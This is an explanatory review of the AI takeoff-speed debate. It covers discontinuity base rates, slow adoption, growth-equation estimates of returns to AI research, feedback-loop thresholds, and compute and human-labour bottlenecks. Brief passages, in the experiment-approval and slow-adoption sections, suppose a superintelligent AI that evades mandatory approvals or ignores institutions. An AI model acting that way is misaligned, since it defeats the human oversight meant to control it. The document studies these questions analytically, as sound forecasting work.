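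AI Impacts also disregards the moment when a measure first rises above zero. The first scooter of a new brand counts as infinitely many years of progress, at the previous rate, in the number of scooters of that brand, but this jump is unimportant. AI Impacts argues that a new technology that mattered would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is reasonable for products that people buy, but such a measure would not give advance warning of the kind of prototype Yudkowsky fears, which never goes on sale.

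The larger limitation comes from measuring jumps in years of past progress. If a technology has been improving by 1% a year, a sudden 22% gain is a 20-year discontinuity. If it has been doubling every year, a sudden sixteenfold gain is only a four-year discontinuity, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The faster AI is already improving, the more it can change without a large discontinuity. AI Impacts acknowledges that an intelligence explosion might involve no large discontinuity, because each step could be only slightly faster than the one before. The base rate is therefore some evidence against a sudden leap, but it barely helps determine whether a continuous takeoff would last ten months or ten years.

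AI Impacts replies to two arguments for a fast takeoff. The first is that many copies of an AI can easily be run, but this is just as true of any other program. A new audio player doesn't transform the world when it spreads to millions of computers, because each copy replaces a slightly worse audio player. Likewise, millions of automated researchers would be a sudden change only if the systems they replaced were much worse. The second argument is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop. AI Impacts replies that positive feedback is common but very rarely becomes fast and persistent enough to dominate. This puts the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion, but they could meet it by measuring how strong the loop is.

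### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect gradual change: adoption, regulation and physical work set the pace even when laboratories move fast. Developers have to turn a new method into a reliable product, people and organisations have to decide to use it, and the largest gains come only after they reorganise their work around it. Electric motors took decades to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine, and better motors would not have made that redesign much quicker.

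Yudkowsky describes some of the same obstacles. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save little time. An AI that could build houses would face the rules that already stop people from building them. But he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because slow adoption can hide a takeoff until a system arrives that can ignore the institutions in its way.

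Cotra and Christiano think Yudkowsky overstates the obstacles to economic gains from AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Cotra replies that AI could bring huge gains in businesses that face little regulation and don't deal directly with the public, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Christiano adds that although some countries might refuse to build new factories and power lines, probably not all would.

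A takeoff inside an AI company doesn't require adoption elsewhere, because the company can use each new system for its own research without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator. The company needs money for computing power, and slow adoption would limit its revenue. However, investors can pay in advance if they expect large profits later, and Christiano expects much of the money to come that way. Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect slow change in offices and hospitals, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress inside AI companies.

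Resistance to using AI could even make a takeoff faster. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano says a hard takeoff would be very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. By then, the systems would be much better than when they could first have sped up the research. The continuity argument therefore depends on people using each intermediate system soon after it becomes useful.

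### Experiments that take a fixed time

A superintelligence that emerged in a laboratory would still need new physical technology to do many of the things people fear or hope it would do. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence can do little to speed up the development of that technology. A more intelligent scientist is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but still has to wait for cells to grow and materials to wear out.

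He turns this into a simple model. With probability β, a researcher goes straight to the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19% of tests, and a superintelligence with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91%, so it progresses 4.8 times as fast. If productive hypotheses are rarer, its advantage grows, but never beyond 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser of hypotheses took about 95 times as long in a physical domain as in a digital one, mostly because each physical test took 100 times as long.

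The formula follows from the assumptions, so a critic should question those. In Luuk's model, researchers test one hypothesis at a time, but a superintelligence might run thousands of experiments in parallel, replace some with computer simulations, or design a single experiment that settles many questions. The ceiling also depends on how good human scientists already are. If their β is 0.001 rather than 0.1, a superintelligence could be up to 900 times as fast. The model makes clear that intelligence doesn't shorten an experiment, but it can't establish how many experiments a superintelligence would need.

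Luuk excludes purely digital work from his conclusion because digital tests can be very quick. AI research is largely digital, so his argument applies mainly to how fast a superintelligence could change the physical world, and only indirectly to how fast AI could become superintelligent. He also found that mandatory approvals reduced the advantage of greater intelligence. In one digital simulation, adding ten approval steps cut that advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Approvals have this effect only if the AI can't evade them, an assumption Yudkowsky would dispute.

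### What better definitions leave unsettled

Some of this dispute disappears once people define their terms. Someone who expects hospitals to take twenty years to adopt AI can agree with someone who expects superintelligence within a year of automated research. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect precursors and accept that a smooth process can have abrupt effects. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk even when they use the same definitions.

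Much of the remaining disagreement about takeoff speed is about how AI research responds as AI takes over more of it. Christiano's series of ever-shorter doublings is possible only if the returns to research effort are high enough, and people disagree about whether they are. They also disagree about whether bottlenecks would hold progress back even if those returns were high, whether the acceleration has already begun, and whether anyone outside the AI companies could see it.

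## Whether AI research speeds itself up faster than ideas get harder to find

Once AI does all the research at a company, each software improvement enlarges the research workforce but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Whether this leads to a software-driven intelligence explosion depends largely on which effect is stronger. Most attempts to find out start from the same equation.

### The growth equation

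The economist Charles Jones developed the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. When economists apply it to AI, A stands for software quality. They often measure A by how much computing power it takes to train a system to a fixed level of ability. If this year's methods need a third as much as last year's, A has tripled. The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is how much A increases per unit of time and E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers.

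The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to more effort at one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or can't divide it up. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

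(dA/dt) ÷ A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve halves each time software quality, A, doubles. Keeping growth steady therefore requires more researchers, and each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of quality. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, a field that doubles its effort eventually has software four times as good as it would have had otherwise. If r is 0.5, the software is about 40% better.

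E depends on hiring while people do the research, but on A once research is fully automated. If a company with a fixed stock of chips halves the computation needed to run each AI researcher, it can run twice as many, so E doubles when A does. This relationship is exact when A measures how efficiently a system runs. If A measures how efficiently a system is trained, the company gets more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that greater capability has the same effect as a proportional increase in headcount, which they admit is questionable.

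With E proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β). As software improves, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. It stays constant if r is 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't settle whether AI progress will accelerate. The Noahpinion essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would mean β is above zero, as it appears to be in farming, drug development and computer hardware. But under full automation, each doubling of software quality supplies 100% more research effort. If r is 1.4, keeping up the pace through that doubling takes only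 64% more effort. If r is 0.8, it takes 138% more, so the extra 100% isn't enough.

### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, one recent estimate of today's pace.

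The table compares their case with an illustrative one in which λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last (a factor of 2^0.2). All times are in months after full automation.

| Doubling | Length if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Total time | Length if λ = 0.8, β = 1 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
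| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. They take about 17 months in the accelerating case and more than six years in the fading one. By the end, each doubling takes the accelerating company about two weeks and the fading one over a year, though both have improved their software by the same amount.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at about 1.4 but halves that difference. Nine doublings then take 25 months, and progress reaches ten times its initial pace after 32 months instead of 17.

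This is a problem because the ratio is the better measured of the two. Ho and Whitfill concede that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They say the data can't determine the exponents separately, and they hope that the overall return is more reliable. The starting pace is also uncertain. Doubling every 4.5 months is more than a sixfold improvement a year, but Ho and Whitfill assume that language-model software improves about threefold a year, which is a doubling every seven and a half months. Starting from that pace would lengthen the 17 months to 29.

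Both cases also leave out the initial jump in pace that a large automated workforce would cause. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this jump separately from any later acceleration. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten in the fading case. Progress becomes 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast, and the nine doublings take about 12 months instead of 75. A fast takeoff is therefore possible even with r below 1, though the burst of progress would fade unless something else kept it going. The jump would be smaller if companies automated research gradually, because they would have used up some of the easier ideas along the way.

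Like Christiano's series of ever-shorter doublings, the accelerating case becomes impossible if it continues too long. All the doublings after the ninth, however many there are, would fit into the following two months. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down here, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord adds that growth could reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrank rapidly toward zero. The equation is more useful for the first few doublings than for the endpoint.

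### Estimating r from past research

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in software for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, taken from the OpenAlex catalogue, and software improvement by existing estimates of how quickly training had become more efficient. If papers doubled every 24 months, for example, and software quality doubled every 16, r would be 1.5.

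A paper count gives more weight to researchers who publish more, which may roughly account for differences in productivity. But it leaves out much of the work inside AI companies, where many people train models without publishing. It also misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper to the language-model count would overcorrect, because most of them contributed nothing to language models.

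Data on software quality over time is even scarcer. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, not yearly measurements, so they had to assume steady progress. They also couldn't fit a curve, so they used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values centred on ordinary exponential growth and giving more weight to those that fitted the data.

The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so values below 1 are also plausible there. The three results shouldn't count as independent confirmations, because the fields share ideas and the estimates come from the same method, so a flaw in that method could push all three in the same direction.

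Ho and Whitfill's second method shows how much the estimate of r depends on the measure of research effort. They combined the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending, which implies that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software quality grew about threefold a year, so r is 0.96, just under the threshold.

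That value, like the others, comes from a period in which both researchers and computing power increased. If the number of researchers grew but computing power did not, Ho and Whitfill's simplest model would cut every estimate to a third of its value, which puts all of them below 1. The size of the cut depends on how well researchers can substitute for computing power, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

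### Why the true value could be lower

The most serious problem with these estimates is that software and computing power grew together throughout the period they cover. Researchers usually estimate software progress by subtracting the contribution of computing power from the total improvement in AI. This method assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but some help much more when developers have a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones.

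Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how badly this could mislead by imagining an extreme case. AI capability, C, depends on training compute, T, and algorithm quality, A, according to

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose A and T both start at 100, so C is 10,000. If both grow tenfold, C grows a hundredfold. An economist who divides out the tenfold increase in compute concludes that algorithms made AI ten times more capable. But if compute had stayed at 100, the same tenfold improvement in algorithms would have had no effect. C would still be 100 × 100. The estimate would be correct as a description of the past and useless for predicting what happens when computing power stops growing.

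Cunningham and colleagues report evidence of a less extreme version of this pattern. They cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest. In logarithmic terms, progress at small scale was less than half as fast as at the largest.

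Davidson gives a possible explanation for such differences. Each increase in computing power lets researchers test algorithms at a scale nobody has tried before, where they find a new set of easy improvements. This would stop if computing power stayed fixed. He cites one estimate that software efficiency doubled every nine months on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Another estimate, from OpenAI, held the level of ability constant and put the doubling time at 16 months. If the slower rate were right for AI research in general and the growth of effort were unchanged, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.8.

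But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more computing power each year. Companies that didn't expect to get more chips would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that work well at small scale, as some academic groups already do. Cunningham and colleagues think that rapid self-improvement with fixed computing power may still be possible, but only if research shifts toward such algorithms. We can't judge from past data how well that would work, because the leading companies haven't had to try it.

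### Why it could be higher

Other problems push the estimates down. Most studies of software progress focus on pretraining and leave out later improvements, such as further training on particular skills and better ways for AI to use tools. Including them would raise measured progress and therefore r, unless the effort behind them grew just as quickly.

The estimate of r also depends on which research is counted as part of the field. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If the companies benefit from academic work, counting only their own staff and chips overstates the growth of research effort, and the true r is higher than the second method suggests. Chan and colleagues say the error could go in either direction for fields defined by paper counts.

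Gains in ability could also add more to research than the assumption of proportionality allows if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, as Chan and colleagues think possible. But Ho and Whitfill point out that if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly grown much more slowly, and slower growth would lower r.

Even with perfect data from the past, applying the equation to an intelligence explosion would require a large extrapolation. Economists have tested it in settings where effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort by a thousand in a few years. The equation also has no limit on how much research people or AI systems can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill mention a proposal by the economist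 Phil Trammell to add such a limit, but it makes the returns harder to estimate.

It is hard to be confident from this evidence whether r is above or below 1. The most important problem is the upward bias from growing computing power, because a software-driven explosion would by definition happen without that growth. Better records of past research could reduce most of the other problems, but correcting this bias requires finding out how much researchers can improve algorithms with a fixed amount of computing power.

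### Testing the loop as it works now

Whether r is above 1 matters directly only after full automation. Today, AI speeds up the work of people who still do much of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI is already useful enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding staff and computing power. This is less extreme than an "intelligence explosion", a term they reserve for growth to infinity in finite time.

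The test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- r, the return to research effort.
- The elasticity of research effort to AI capability, or how much more research a company gets done when its AI is more capable.
- The elasticity of AI capability to software quality, or how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

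The product measures the strength of the whole loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort leads to better algorithms. The product plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy.

The condition that r must be above 1 assumes full automation and no other bottleneck. In that case, a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to research effort, so the second and third elasticities multiply to 1, leaving only r. With partial automation, the same improvement adds less, so r has to be higher. It has to be above 2 if the improvement adds 0.5%, and above 5 if it adds 0.2%. Someone who believes that r is 1.4 can therefore consistently think that full automation would lead to an explosion and that today's loop is far too weak to produce one.

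Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the three numbers and ask how large the remaining one would have to be. For r, they divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple each year, so r is 1. For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 went with a rise of roughly 6.5 ECI points. They assume that an equal improvement in algorithms raises the score by the same amount.

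One point on the index therefore takes about a 15% improvement in software (1 ÷ 6.5). Since r is 1, that improvement takes about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each extra point increases research effort by at least as much as the next point requires, so the threshold is about 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

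No study has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold increase over 16 points gives

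4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself.

The 9% is more of an upper limit than a best estimate. The engineers estimated the fourfold increase themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The estimate also comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points may not match. Finally, it applies only to tasks that people do, which are just part of research. If engineers work four times as fast but their experiments need as much computing power as before, the company's research doesn't become four times as productive.

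However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If AI made engineers only 20% more productive over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, almost exactly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

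The threshold is uncertain as well, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast software improves. Keeping their other inputs unchanged, those estimates give very different thresholds:

| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
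| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, the figure they use | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, but under the lowest, even 40% would not be. The calibration shows which measurements matter, but it is weak evidence of how close AI is to the threshold.

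Passing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose training has two stages that each account for half the cost, and AI is only good at improving one of them. Making that stage 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost by a little less than half. Further improvements to it save almost nothing, because the other stage now accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new kinds of AI system. A company might see its software improve faster and faster for several months, then slow down as its AI runs out of improvements it can find.

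### Why Naam finds a wider gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is considerably more sceptical. In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a factor of only 1.8, since the productivity gain would need to rise from about 9% to 15% per point. If Naam means the same kind of loop strength, today's value would be 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0.56.

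Changing two inputs, the productivity gain from AI and the share of research that depends on labour, is enough to produce a gap as wide as Naam's. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which technical workers put their gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. If labour's share is one third, as Ho and Whitfill's weights imply, a percentage increase in workers' productivity raises research effort by only a third of that percentage. The table shows the effects of these changes, and what happens if software progress is faster instead.

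| Inputs | Loop strength | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain, r of 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| Twofold productivity gain | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| Fourfold gain, but labour is one third of research effort | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Twofold gain, and labour is one third of research effort | 0.09 | 11 times |
| Fourfold gain, r of 2.1 | 1.18 | None |

Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold gain is probably too high and that labour is only part of research, but they don't adjust the 9% for either. Making both adjustments brings their result close to the top of Naam's range, though he may have reached that range by other steps. His figure is therefore plausible for the loop as it works today, provided that r is near 1. If software is improving tenfold each year for only a threefold increase in effort, the gap is much smaller or has already closed.

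Naam's own evidence also suggests that the gain from AI is modest. He cites OpenAI's records of its internal research, in which its models worked without human help 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. The models might still save researchers a lot of time on longer tasks, but a person has to step in regularly.

He goes much further in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that the loop is probably too weak even if AI does all the research and coding. With full automation and effort proportional to software quality, the strength of the loop is r. A strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would be below all three of Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals, the lowest of which starts at 0.38. For the loop to stay this weak after full automation, effort would have to grow much more slowly than software quality, or past research would have to be a poor guide to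 what AI researchers can achieve.

Naam gives some reason to expect this. In the experiments he reviews, running many AI agents in parallel finishes work sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. This would make λ lower for AI than for people. Copies of one model may be more likely than different people to try the same approaches and miss the same things.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that points the same way. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost more at first, around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but its returns fell much more slowly as spending rose. The agents' curve comes from a single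 run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. It also shows the limits of only one generation of models, whereas a feedback loop would keep replacing them with better ones.

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose researchers find an improvement without help from AI. If the loop has a strength of 0.56, that improvement leads to others worth 0.56 times as much, which lead to others in turn. The total is

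1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

times the original gain. In Naam's range, the total is only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original. At a strength of 0.9, it would be ten times, although the later gains would take longer to arrive. A company approaching the threshold could therefore see much faster progress well before the loop could sustain itself, as long as it kept adding people and chips.

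## Whether computing power, human work or time would hold progress back

The growth equation behind r includes only research effort and the difficulty of finding ideas. Even if a company's r were well above 1, its automated researchers could still be short of chips, held up by work that only people can do, or waiting months for a training run to finish. Some of these bottlenecks could prevent a fast takeoff, while others would limit its top speed or end it early.

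### Chips for experiments

Suppose an AI company gets ten times as many researchers but no additional chips. If researchers can substitute for computing power, research speeds up a lot, because the new staff can choose experiments more carefully, try ideas at small scale first and learn more from each result. If every promising idea needs its own large experiment, most of the new staff will spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

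Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers can replace chips. It is 0 if extra researchers are useless without extra chips. The table shows how much total research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no chips, assuming it starts out spending equally on both.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
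|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 15 times | 270 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is below 1, the two are complements, and a company with a fixed number of chips can raise its research effort only up to a ceiling by adding researchers. Whitfill and Wu show that software improvements alone can produce an explosion in this case only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because it would mean that a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without AI.

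They tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies have bought, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of computing power. They looked at how much computing power per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in the relative price of computing goes with a 2% rise in computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2.

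Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they treated raw computing power as the input to research. Computing became much cheaper over the period, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests they were using it in place of people.

The answer reversed when they counted experiments close to the size of a frontier training run instead. Those runs grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something whose relative price is rising probably can't replace it with something else. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers add nothing.

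So the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers already use small training runs to predict how well much larger ones will perform, and they may find better ways to do this. But an invention like the transformer gives most of its benefit at large scale, so a small test could understate its value.

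A one-off improvement in prediction wouldn't be enough to escape the bottleneck. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the frontier size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments, but that number then stays the same while the AI workforce keeps growing. They would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves either, because they increase what chips can do in experiments and in frontier runs by the same proportion.

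Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took only 10%. The definitions may not match, but this gives experiments nine times as much computing power as training, rather than a third as much. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way, which makes researchers and chips weak complements.

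An elasticity of 0.89 would rule out an endless explosion but not a fast takeoff. To see why, take the growth equation with λ and β both equal to 1, and assume that software now improves threefold a year. If a company's research effort jumps to M times its present level and stays there, progress is faster than today's until the software is M times better. The company's gains are then as follows:

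- If M is 2, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.5, it makes about eight months of progress in five and a half months.
- If M is 15, the result of a thousand times the researchers at an elasticity of 0.89, it makes two and a half years of progress in ten months.
- If M is 270, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.89, it makes five years of progress in eleven months.

Five years of progress may not be enough to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it, but a safety researcher would have to prepare for the possibility that it is. It would help to know the elasticity much more precisely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

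### Work that only people can do

GovAI economist Karthik Tadepalli shares Chan and colleagues' doubt that enough mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one, although the growth equation implies that they could. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of computing on the tasks it already performs. Efficiency determines effective compute, the total research work that AI can do on the company's chips.

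The table uses his formula to show how the two combine. It gives the company's research capacity as a multiple of what its human staff could do alone. It assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, which means that extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little on another.

| AI's effective compute (human staff = 1) | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
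| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 |

If AI can do only as much work as the human staff, it can at most double research capacity. This holds even if AI can perform nearly every task, because the same small amount of AI work is then spread over more tasks. If people still have to do half the tasks, increasing AI's work from 100 to 10,000 units has almost no effect, because the human half limits the pace of research. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

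The table also shows that leaving some work to people limits speed less than it might seem. If people do a tenth of the work, the earlier tenfold limit on speed applies only if abundant work on other tasks can't compensate at all. The limit is 100-fold in the table and about 370-fold at the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses.

In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates. One is the growth of effective compute. The other is the growth of the human ceiling, which rises as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. For progress to keep accelerating, both have to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli turns this into a return for each, which has to be above 1:

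efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A lower σ makes the capability condition harder to meet, because the tasks humans still do then hold back the rest more.

Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore slightly more than doubles AI's efficiency, which is barely enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

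No one has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so he estimates the capability return indirectly. He starts with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing power. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above 1.

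These figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in 7%. He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. One of the estimates he pools for efficiency growth is 3.2-fold a year, which would give returns of 1.36 if used alone. Another is about 9% a year, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale and would give returns of 0.1.

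The estimate of the capability return is probably less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but a short task can be hard to automate if it requires good judgement, such as deciding which research direction to abandon. METR's tests consist of software and research tasks with measured human completion times, and such tasks may be easier to automate than the rest of a researcher's job. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They report that GPT-6, OpenAI's recent model, still fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

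Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so a company could meet both of his conditions and still not have enough of it. On the other hand, he assumes that people still do some of the work at every level of technology. If AI eventually does all of it, the limit set by human work disappears.

### Acceleration through hardware

Making more chips would relieve a shortage, and AI could help with that too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), as described by Chan and colleagues, considers software and hardware research together. It finds that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks stay hard to automate. Explosive growth here means that quantities such as automated research labour grow to infinity in finite time.

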